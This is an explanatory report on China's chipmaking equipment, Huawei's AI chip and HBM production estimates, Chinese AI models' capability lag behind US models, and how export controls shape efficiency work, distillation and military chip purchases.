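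| Machine | Furthest stage reported | Basis of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Langdao Silex EUV source | Produces light, as a component without a scanner | Company specifications |
| Shenzhen EUV prototype | Produces light in an assembled machine, but no working chips | Unnamed sources |
| SMEE 28 nm immersion scanner | Verification, which AI Futures Project doubts | Trade press |
| Yuliangsheng and Aishengna immersion scanners | Factory tests, with first deliveries planned for 2026 | Unnamed sources |
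| SMEE KrF and i-line scanners | Production use, with no published yield | Company statement |
| Naura and AMEC etching machines | Volume production | Company accounts and market data |

The evidence gets weaker as the machines get more advanced, partly because companies that depend on second-hand foreign parts have good reason to hide their progress. But state-backed projects also have reason to publicize theirs. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that these projects are under pressure to show results and that prototypes attract funding. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, recalled that a Chinese ArF machine caused excitement a few years ago, but he has not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

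Outsiders could underestimate the Shenzhen project because of its secrecy, or overestimate Langdao's because of its publicity. Orders from chipmakers are harder to distort. If SMIC ran a first batch of immersion scanners for a year and then bought a second, that would be better evidence of progress than any exhibition.

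## How many AI chips can China make, and how good are they?

SMIC makes China's most advanced AI chips on imported machines, because the Chinese immersion scanners now in factory tests are not ready to replace ASML's. Huawei designs most of these chips, and in 2026 a shortage of fast memory limits its output more than SMIC's factory capacity does.

### Printing 7 nm chips without EUV

One exposure on an immersion DUV scanner prints lines about 86 nm apart. A 7 nm chip needs closer lines, so a foundry can coat the sides of each line with a thin film and then remove the line. This leaves two walls of film for each original line, which doubles the density of the pattern. Repeating the process gives lines about 21 nm apart, and further exposures cut them to length. For less regular patterns, the foundry etches one set of shapes, coats the wafer again and prints a second set in the gaps.

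Without EUV, the extra exposures add up quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip has ten fine layers, each needing one exposure with EUV or four with immersion DUV. A factory that starts 60,000 wafers a month would need 1.8 million extra exposures a month with DUV. These would occupy 14 more scanners if each exposed 200 wafers an hour and ran 90% of the time. If each extra exposure also spoiled 0.5% of the chips, the factory would lose 14% of its output.

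SMIC's densest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips, fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

SMIC does not publish its 7 nm yields, but Epoch AI gives an example in which a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres yields 70%. By the yield formula used earlier, that means about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, the two dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, each about 665 square millimetres, would yield 18%. The two dies in the newer Ascend 950, each about 400 square millimetres, would yield 35%.

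At those yields, a wafer would provide enough good dies for about 7 of the 910Cs or 25 of the 950s. The 950 is slower by some measures, but Huawei would still get more than twice as much computing power from each wafer with it. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies because of yield. Real yields may be better than in this example, which ignores spare parts on the die.

### Why memory is the bottleneck

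CXMT started in Hefei in 2016 with patents and engineers from Qimonda, a German company that went bankrupt in 2009. The city's investment companies paid for about 80% of the first phase and kept funding CXMT through almost a decade of losses. It has become the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones, but so far it makes very little HBM.

The table shows estimates from Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, another SemiAnalysis study.

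| End of year | CXMT wafers per month | Used for HBM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

Wang and colleagues also assume that CXMT loses most of its HBM production to defects. In their estimate, 35% of the memory dies work and 70% of the finished stacks do, for an overall yield of about 25%. These stacks have eight layers, and taller ones are harder to make. At the same success rate per layer, only 59% of 12-layer stacks would work.

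CXMT also has little commercial reason to make more HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and earns a higher margin. A worldwide shortage has pushed prices up so far that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), seven times what it was a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). CXMT did not mention HBM in its plans for the money from its stock market listing.

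The export controls have given CXMT captive customers for HBM, but these customers compete with buyers of ordinary memory for wafers. Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to shift more wafers to HBM. They also report that some foreign HBM still reaches China through third countries in partly assembled modules, and that Chinese companies then remove the memory.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

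Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. It based this on how many chips each source of memory could support. The last column of the table multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed relative to an H100, which is about 0.51 for the 950 and 0.76 for the 910C.

| Chip | Memory source | Chips | Approximate H100-equivalents |
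|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The total of about 870,000 is close to Epoch AI's own median of 880,000 H100-equivalents. For Nvidia it estimates 5.9 million chips and 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's share is:

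0.88 / 23 = 3.8% of Nvidia's output

Nvidia makes 5.9 / 1.5, or about 3.9, times as many chips. Its average chip is rated at 3.9 H100-equivalents and Huawei's at 0.59, a ratio of about 6.6. Multiplying the two gives:

3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26 times Huawei's output

At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share reaches only 6%. The weakest part of the estimate is the amount of smuggled memory, which Epoch AI inferred from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls highly speculative. But smuggled memory in 2026 accounts for only about 5% of Huawei's computing power in the table, so even a large error would not change the comparison with Nvidia much.

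Shipments so far are roughly consistent with the estimate. The market research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). To reach 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 60% more in the second half than in the first. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million.

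About a third of the chips, with more than 40% of the computing power, depend on foreign HBM. The chips with Chinese HBM provide only about 0.5% as much computing power as Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, claims that Huawei would produce less than half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. That claim fits Epoch AI's figures only if one excludes every Huawei chip that uses foreign HBM or slower memory. A hundredfold increase from 880,000 would be almost four times what Nvidia will produce in 2026.

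### Why SemiAnalysis sees much more capacity

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory. They estimated SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nm and below as 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these estimates conservative. Huawei was also building its own factories.

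Five million 910Cs need 10 million good dies. At the 18% yield in Epoch AI's example, making them would take about 700,000 wafers, almost all SMIC could process in a year at 60,000 a month. At a 50% yield, it would take about a third of that capacity. The 5 million figure is therefore plausible only if SMIC's yields are much better than in the example or SMIC makes few other advanced chips, such as phone processors.

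Huawei's expected output of 1.5 million is much less demanding. Even at the example's low yields, it would need roughly 9,000 wafers a month, or about 15% of SMIC's advanced capacity, not counting packaging losses. This supports SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI's view that memory is the tighter limit in 2026.

Epoch AI also agrees fairly closely with Patel and colleagues about Chinese HBM. It estimates 240,000 Huawei chips, just below their forecast of 250,000 to 300,000, although for a different chip model. They differ on the other sources of memory. Patel and colleagues assumed no smuggling and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading AI models. Epoch AI thinks the foreign stockpile lasted longer than they forecast, with enough left for another 280,000 chips, and half the chips in its estimate use slower memory. Huawei got around part of the HBM shortage by designing a chip that does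 not need it.

### Other Chinese chipmakers

IDC's figures imply that customers in China received about 2 million AI chips in the first half of 2026. Nvidia supplied 34% of them and Huawei 28%. Alibaba's T-Head had 7%, or about 140,000 chips, followed by Cambricon with 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin with 4% and Hygon with 3%. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, while nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more.

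Newer companies are growing quickly from a low base. Zhang reported that Moore Threads and MetaX, which both design graphics processors, each had revenue of about 1.5 billion yuan in the third quarter. Moore Threads had grown almost nineteenfold in a year, but the two companies together earned less than 3% as much as CXMT.

These companies compete with Huawei for Chinese HBM. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028, and that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power in Chinese-designed AI chips. On those assumptions, all Chinese designers together would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, a little under 5% of Nvidia's output. According to a Chinese study cited by Zhang, China supplied 6% of the world's AI chips by value in the first half of the year, and the United States supplied 94%.

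SMIC's overall utilization rate is a weak guide to its AI chip production. SMIC used 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter, up from 93.7% in the second, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026). That figure covers all its factories, which can process the equivalent of 1.117 million 200 mm wafers a month. Lines processing 60,000 of the larger 300 mm wafers a month would account for about 12% of that capacity by area, so SMIC could report nearly the same figure whether its 7 nm lines were full or had room to spare.

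Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, credited AI for part of the third quarter's growth. The products he named were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). AI servers need all of these, but SMIC can make them on older processes.

### What rated performance leaves out

H100-equivalents measure only a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed, but how well a chip runs an AI model also depends on its memory speed. A model answers a question in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole question at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, called decode, it produces the answer one piece at a time and has to read the model from memory again for each piece. A chip with fast arithmetic but slow memory therefore does well at prefill and badly at decode.

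Huawei designed two versions of the 950 around this difference. The 950PR, for prefill, moves 1.6 terabytes a second between processor and memory. The 950DT, for decode, has HBM and moves 4 terabytes a second. Nvidia's B300 moves 8, twice as much as the 950DT, but its lead is larger in 4-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in running AI models, where it is 6.75 times as fast. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, at which the two would offer the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei has not announced a price.

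The rating also doesn't measure how well chips work together. Nvidia joins 72 chips in a rack, and each can send data to any other at 0.9 terabytes a second. Between racks, the speed drops to a ninth of that. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, planned for the end of 2026, will link 8,192. A full SuperPoD will have 114 times as many chips as a rack of B300s and, on paper, about 17 times as much 4-bit computing power.

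Huawei cannot give thousands of chips full-speed connections to one another. In the SuperPoD, 64 chips share a rack, 16 racks form a group and eight groups form the whole system. Each chip can send data into the network at Huawei's advertised speed of about 1 terabyte a second in each direction, but data going to a distant rack may have to wait at a crowded switch. The design suits models that divide into many small parts, because the software can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published measurements of the network's performance when traffic has to cross the whole system.

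Thousands of chips also need more switches, cables and electricity, and more parts can fail. Huawei's less mature software wastes some of the chips' speed as well, so Epoch AI thinks counting in H100-equivalents probably understates Huawei's disadvantage.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Satellite images offer a separate check on how many Chinese chips are in use. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye used them to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). They estimated the site's electrical power from its rooftop cooling equipment, then calculated how many chips that power could run. They judged which buildings were running partly from moving fans and water vapour above the cooling towers.

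Horinger has an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation, which together equal about 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). That makes it one of China's largest AI data centres, although two others may match or slightly exceed it. It had about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5%.

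Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the computing equipment at Horinger draws 170 megawatts. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, before cooling. An actual H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling. China has plenty of electricity, so this inefficiency matters less than the shortage of chips. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

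A comparison of single sites partly reflects how companies choose to spread their chips. Horinger uses about 11% of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026, so Huawei could in principle build a larger centre. But even a site with every 910C sold by then would have had about 690,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Colossus 2's total.

### Projections to 2030

Epoch AI's projections to 2028 count only Chinese-made HBM, because stockpiles are running out and smuggling is hard to predict. The gap with Nvidia then depends on how much working HBM each company has and how much computing power it gets from each gigabyte.

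| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory speed | 71 times | 32 times |

By 2028 Huawei would produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents a year, about 1% of Nvidia's output, or 3.2% measured by memory speed. CXMT's expansion would close most of the memory gap, but Nvidia's chips would improve faster than Huawei's, so more HBM would help Huawei less than it would today. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, for more than $40 billion, it would still produce about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

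Epoch AI offers a rougher and deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030. If Chinese companies could process 2 million memory wafers a month and used 30% of them for HBM, Huawei might produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That would be about 14 to 20 times its expected total for 2026, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

Huawei originally planned to double the speed of its chips in each of the next two generations, reaching four times the 950's speed with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only 20% denser, so the remaining improvement, a factor of about 3.3, would have to come mainly from larger dies or more dies in each package. A larger package contains more parts that can fail, and each failure wastes the good dies and memory in the package. TSMC is also expanding its packages, from 5.5 times the area of the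 largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

Epoch AI's longer analysis projects that the speed gap between individual chips will widen from almost 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. The 2027 figure matches the ratio between Nvidia's Rubin, at 35 petaflops (quadrillions of operations a second) in 4-bit arithmetic, and Huawei's Ascend 950, at 2 petaflops. But in September 2026 Huawei brought forward its next chips, and the first Ascend 960 is now due in early 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to *Ascend 910*, a reference page on Huawei's AI chips.

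The new chips should also be faster than Huawei first planned. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei's clusters of 15,488 chips will reach 120 exaflops. If that figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, each chip would deliver about 7.7 petaflops, nearly twice the original target of 4. Rubin would then be about 4.5 times as fast as Huawei's chip.

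Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's new plan targets a sevenfold improvement over two generations, but they still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind through 2030. Some of the improvement comes from redesigning the chips for low-precision arithmetic, so other work would benefit less. If Huawei delivers the planned chips on time, the gap between individual chips may grow less than Epoch AI projected.

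### LogicFolding

In the longer term, Huawei plans to compensate for SMIC's low transistor density by stacking two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The transistors stay the same size, but twice as many fit in each square millimetre of chip area. Some signals can also take a short vertical path instead of a long one across the chip. Tiny copper pads pressed directly together connect the layers. This process, called hybrid bonding, is already used by YMTC in its flash memory.

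Huawei is using LogicFolding in phone chips first. It reports that the 2026 Kirin, its first folded processor, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than the previous Kirin, uses 41% less power and runs 13% faster. The power and speed figures come from different settings, so a phone cannot have both benefits at once. Huawei plans to put LogicFolding in an AI chip for the first time in 2030 and aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process in 2031.

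Folding a large AI chip is much harder than folding a phone chip. If 70% of phone dies work, both layers work in about half of two-die stacks. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, and both layers would work in about 1% of stacks. A manufacturer can avoid much of this loss by testing the dies and bonding only good ones, but Epoch AI thinks that LogicFolding depends mainly on machines that bond whole wafers, which doesn't allow this selection. An AI chip also produces hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about 10 for a phone chip, and heat from the inner layer is hard to remove.

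The controls helped steer Huawei towards this route. They block sales of the lithography machines it would need to make smaller transistors, but not sales of most bonding machines. China's share of sales at the Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of one type of hybrid bonder, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. The controls already cover some of the tools for drilling and filling connections through the silicon, and Huawei will need these tools more when it moves beyond two layers.

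Nvidia is also expected to stack logic in its 2028 Feynman chips. Two layers made on TSMC's 1.6 nm process would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, almost four times as many as the single-layer Ascend chips Huawei plans to sell that year.

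## What have the restrictions done to Chinese AI and its military use?

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. Huawei will make about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but on broad tests in the first seven months of the year, the best Chinese models matched American ones released four to eight months earlier.

### Measuring the gap

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, treats models like students sitting an exam. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

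probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

It then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. A Chinese model's lag is the time since an American model first reached the same θ.

By this method, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek's model, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

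In June the Beijing company Z.AI released GLM-5.2, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged similar to a six-month-old American model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's lag on two indexes, one from Epoch AI and one from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

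| Chinese model | Lag in months | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 | CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 | Tests that DeepSeek chose |
| GLM-5.2 | About 6 | CAISI's tests |
| Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 | Epoch AI's index, from preliminary results |
| Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 | Artificial Analysis's index |

Epoch AI's index uses a statistical method similar to CAISI's. Artificial Analysis sets its index's weights itself and gives 58% to agent tasks and short coding problems, so scaling01 considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness. Kimi K3 also beat the best American models in a front-end coding test, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It did much worse on Epoch AI's hard mathematics problems, trailing a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

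The estimates of four to eight months are the most reliable for overall capability because they cover many kinds of task and rely less on tests that developers choose or train for. They are also consistent with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

Percentages make the gap look smaller. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October. The size of a percentage gap depends heavily on how hard the test is. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, against 98.7% for GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 42%, against 78% for GPT-5.5.

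All these lags measure how long China took to match earlier American models. Matching today's best American model could take longer. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, around March 2027, a wait of 11 months. The projection assumed that Chinese progress would continue at its earlier pace, but Washington has since restricted rented computing power.

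### What developers blame

Chinese developers have complained about access to chips for years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research on its next models.

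In December, MiniMax founder Yan Junjie called the shortage of computing power the biggest constraint on developing the company's M4 model, according to the Korean news report *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (정, 2026). He rated the model 50 out of 100. Founders have an interest in blaming US restrictions for a weak product, but Yan was also unusually frank about the product itself.

The November rule on rented computing has made the complaints more specific. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI has already missed its November target for GLM-5.5. One source expects the rule to push the launch into 2027, but blames part of the existing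 delay on American companies' efforts to stop Z.AI from training on their models' answers.

A rough calculation shows how a shortage of chips might turn into a lag. Suppose better methods divide the computing power needed for a given capability by *g* each year, and a developer has 1/*R* as much computing power as its rival. If both use equally good methods, the developer reaches each capability later by

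lag in years = ln R / ln g

Without stricter enforcement, Rhodium Group's ratio of American to Chinese computing power in 2027 would put *R* at 6. The lag would then be a year if *g* is also 6, or about 20 months if *g* is 3.

The shortage could therefore explain the whole measured lag, and something must be partly offsetting the shortage. Chinese companies may be concentrating their chips on fewer projects, which a national total of computing power would not show. They may also be using their chips more efficiently or learning from American models.

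### Using less computation per answer

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. In most layers, a small router picks eight of 256 "experts", or groups of parameters. A model that used all its parameters for every token would need about 18 times as much arithmetic.

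V3 also saves memory with multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in May 2024. As a language model generates text, it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, it stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token: keys, which are used to calculate how relevant the token is, and values, which carry the token's content. The chip has to read all these numbers again for each new token, so reading from memory can slow it down when the document is long.

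V3 has 128 attention heads, which make these comparisons in parallel. With ordinary attention, each head would store 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value, or 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek instead trains the model to compress the token's internal representation *h* into a short list *c* of 512 numbers, from which it can compute the keys *k* and values *v*:

c = W₁h,  k = W₂c,  v = W₃c

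The *W*s are tables of learned numbers. The model stores only *c*, plus 64 numbers that record the token's position. It does not even have to rebuild the keys, because comparing a query *q* with a key gives the same result as comparing a transformed query with *c*:

q · (W₂c) = (W₂ᵀq) · c

In each layer, the store shrinks from 32,768 numbers per token to 576. Over V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, that is about 70 kilobytes per token instead of 4 megabytes, so a document of 100,000 tokens takes 7 gigabytes instead of 400. The saving over competing models is smaller because they shrink the store in other ways. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in which groups of heads share keys and values, needs about 516 kilobytes per token, seven times as much as V3. The method suits Chinese chips, whose memory is slower than that of Nvidia's best chips.

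Low-precision arithmetic saves memory and time, because an 8-bit number takes half the space of a 16-bit one and a chip built for 8-bit arithmetic can usually process twice as many per second. But small values can round to zero. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8 bits by splitting the numbers into small blocks, giving each block its own scale, and keeping the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. In August 2025 it adopted a variant of the 8-bit format that it said was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips.

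### Software for Chinese chips

Most AI developers write their models in a framework such as PyTorch, which relies on Nvidia's CUDA software to run on Nvidia's chips. CUDA includes thousands of small programs, called kernels, for operations such as multiplying tables of numbers. To run on another company's chip, a model needs an equivalent of each kernel it uses. The model won't run if one is missing, and it can run much more slowly than the chip allows if one is badly written.

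Huawei has its own framework, MindSpore, and an equivalent of CUDA called CANN, which it began opening to outside programmers in 2025. But software that works only on Huawei's chips does little to help Cambricon or Hygon, and a developer who buys chips from several suppliers would have to repeat much of the work for each.

FlagOS, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, tries to solve this by letting programmers write a kernel once and compile it for different chips. 정 reports that it supports 35 chips from 21 manufacturers. Code may still run slowly on a supported chip, since a shared kernel is often slower than one tuned for a particular chip.

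Running a finished model on Chinese chips is easier than training one, because a fault interrupts a few answers instead of weeks of work. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that an open-source project adapting the vLLM software to Huawei's chips lists support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported.

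### Training on Chinese chips

Training has been harder. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to its R1 model on Ascend chips, met persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training.

Other companies have since completed large training runs on Chinese chips. In early December 2026, China Telecom released a preview of Xing 4.1, a 285-billion-parameter model. The company used 8,192 Ascend 910Cs and MindSpore for the whole process, and says that fitting the model to the chips raised training speed by 15% to 30%. In June, the delivery company Meituan finished training LongCat 2.0 on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. ByteDance has also used Chinese chips for the first and longest stage of training its Seed-OSS model. All three accounts come from 정, who repeats reports from the state-owned Global Times.

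China Telecom's cluster has a rated speed equal to about 6,200 H100s. If it achieved 30% of that speed, a common level for large runs, it could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about three weeks. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took roughly 20 times as much computation as V3, though it labels the estimate speculative. A run of that size would take the same cluster more than 13 months. If Meituan's accelerators were as fast as 910Cs, they could complete the GPT-5-sized run in about ten weeks.

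A Chinese company with 50,000 domestic chips can therefore attempt a very large training run. But it also needs chips for the many experiments that come before a final run and for serving users. If it uses most of its chips on one run for ten weeks, it has few left for either.

### Giving models away

Chinese companies publish the weights, or learned parameters, of many of their best models, so anyone can download and run them. This helps developers that are short of chips, because customers can run the models on their own hardware.

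Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for links between this shift and American policy. Around major US policy announcements, programmers copied a typical Chinese language-model project to work on it 0.143 more times a week, compared with 0.012 more for an American one. The difference was largest around export controls on computing power. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also focused relatively more on compressing models and running them efficiently.

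These are associations, and DeepSeek's growing popularity or a general boom in Chinese AI could explain some of them. China's government was promoting open-source software in 2015, long before the chip controls. Publishing weights also helps a little-known company win users abroad, whether or not it has enough chips.

### Learning from American models

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that shows the practice has become common. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, expanded them into 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to improve an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to Chinese teams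 because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it.

Distillation is legal and common in other countries, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. A US official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and said engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

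Outsiders cannot directly measure how much distillation has contributed. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese companies began improving faster than American ones between August and October 2025, and scaling01 considers distillation a possible cause. The faster improvement could also reflect the relative ease of following a leader, or the index's emphasis on skills that developers can readily train for. The delay to GLM-5.5 is better evidence, because progress slowed when American models' answers became harder to get, but that account comes from one unnamed source. If it is right, continued access to American technology is part of the reason Chinese models lag by so little.

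### Did scarcity cause the efficiency?

Many of the efficiency methods that Chinese companies use came from companies with plenty of chips. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published an influential mixture-of-experts design in 2017, and in 2019 Shazeer proposed letting attention heads share keys and values to save memory. Efficiency helps even the richest companies, since they can serve more customers with the same chips.

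American companies' recent models are also efficient. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and DeepSeek released V3.1, which took 3.6 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI scores their capabilities at 139.6 and 138.5, a difference well within the margin of error. DeepSeek's cost advantage is also modest, even though scarcity supposedly forced the company to be frugal. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than OpenAI's similarly capable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

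Not all Chinese models are small and efficient, either. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it by far the largest open-weight model at its release, and scaling01 finds that it reasons less efficiently than competing American models.

Some of DeepSeek's work was a direct response to the controls. To make up for the slower links of Nvidia's H800, DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processor blocks to manage data movement, overlapped that movement with calculation, and limited how many servers each token could be sent to. A company with H100s would have had less reason to do this. Latent attention is a weaker example, because the H800 had the same memory as the H100, and DeepSeek introduced the method months before the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory.

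The controls therefore probably had more effect on which efficiency problems Chinese engineers worked on, and how urgently, than on whether they sought efficiency. American companies can also adopt the methods DeepSeek publishes and apply them to many more chips.

### What the Chinese military buys

When the US government introduced the 2022 controls, it said China was using advanced computing to build military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, and to make faster and more accurate military decisions. Public purchasing records show that China's military seeks American AI chips, usually in small numbers. In a 2022 study of orders from 2020, CSET identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. It found no public orders for advanced Chinese chips.

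Small purchases continued after the controls. Reuters reported that a military unit in Wuxi sought three Nvidia A100s in October 2023 and one H100 in January 2024. By 2025 demand was changing. Reuters found about a dozen military tenders that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, saw more contractors promising to use only Chinese hardware such as Huawei's chips. Public tenders leave out secret purchases, so they are better evidence of what the military wants than of how much it has.

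### Few chips or many

Controls on data-centre chips barely affect the computing done inside weapons. A drone needs only one small, low-power chip to recognise targets. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer sold for robots, in a Russian attack drone. Missile guidance and radar processing also depend on chips small and rugged enough to fit in the weapon, many of them made with older manufacturing processes.

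Planning staff and intelligence analysts can use a trained language model on modest hardware. Stored at four bits per parameter, Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of 11 Ascend 910Cs. A military unit could run it on two eight-chip servers without asking Moonshot's permission, and could do the same with an American open-weight model. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military described building an intelligence tool, ChatBIT, on an early version of Meta's Llama.

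Simulating nuclear explosions or hypersonic flight takes a supercomputer, but these simulations rely on high-precision arithmetic, at which AI chips are much weaker. China has built some of the world's fastest supercomputers with processors it designed itself, although Phytium, which supplied some of those processors, relied on TSMC to make its chips until 2021.

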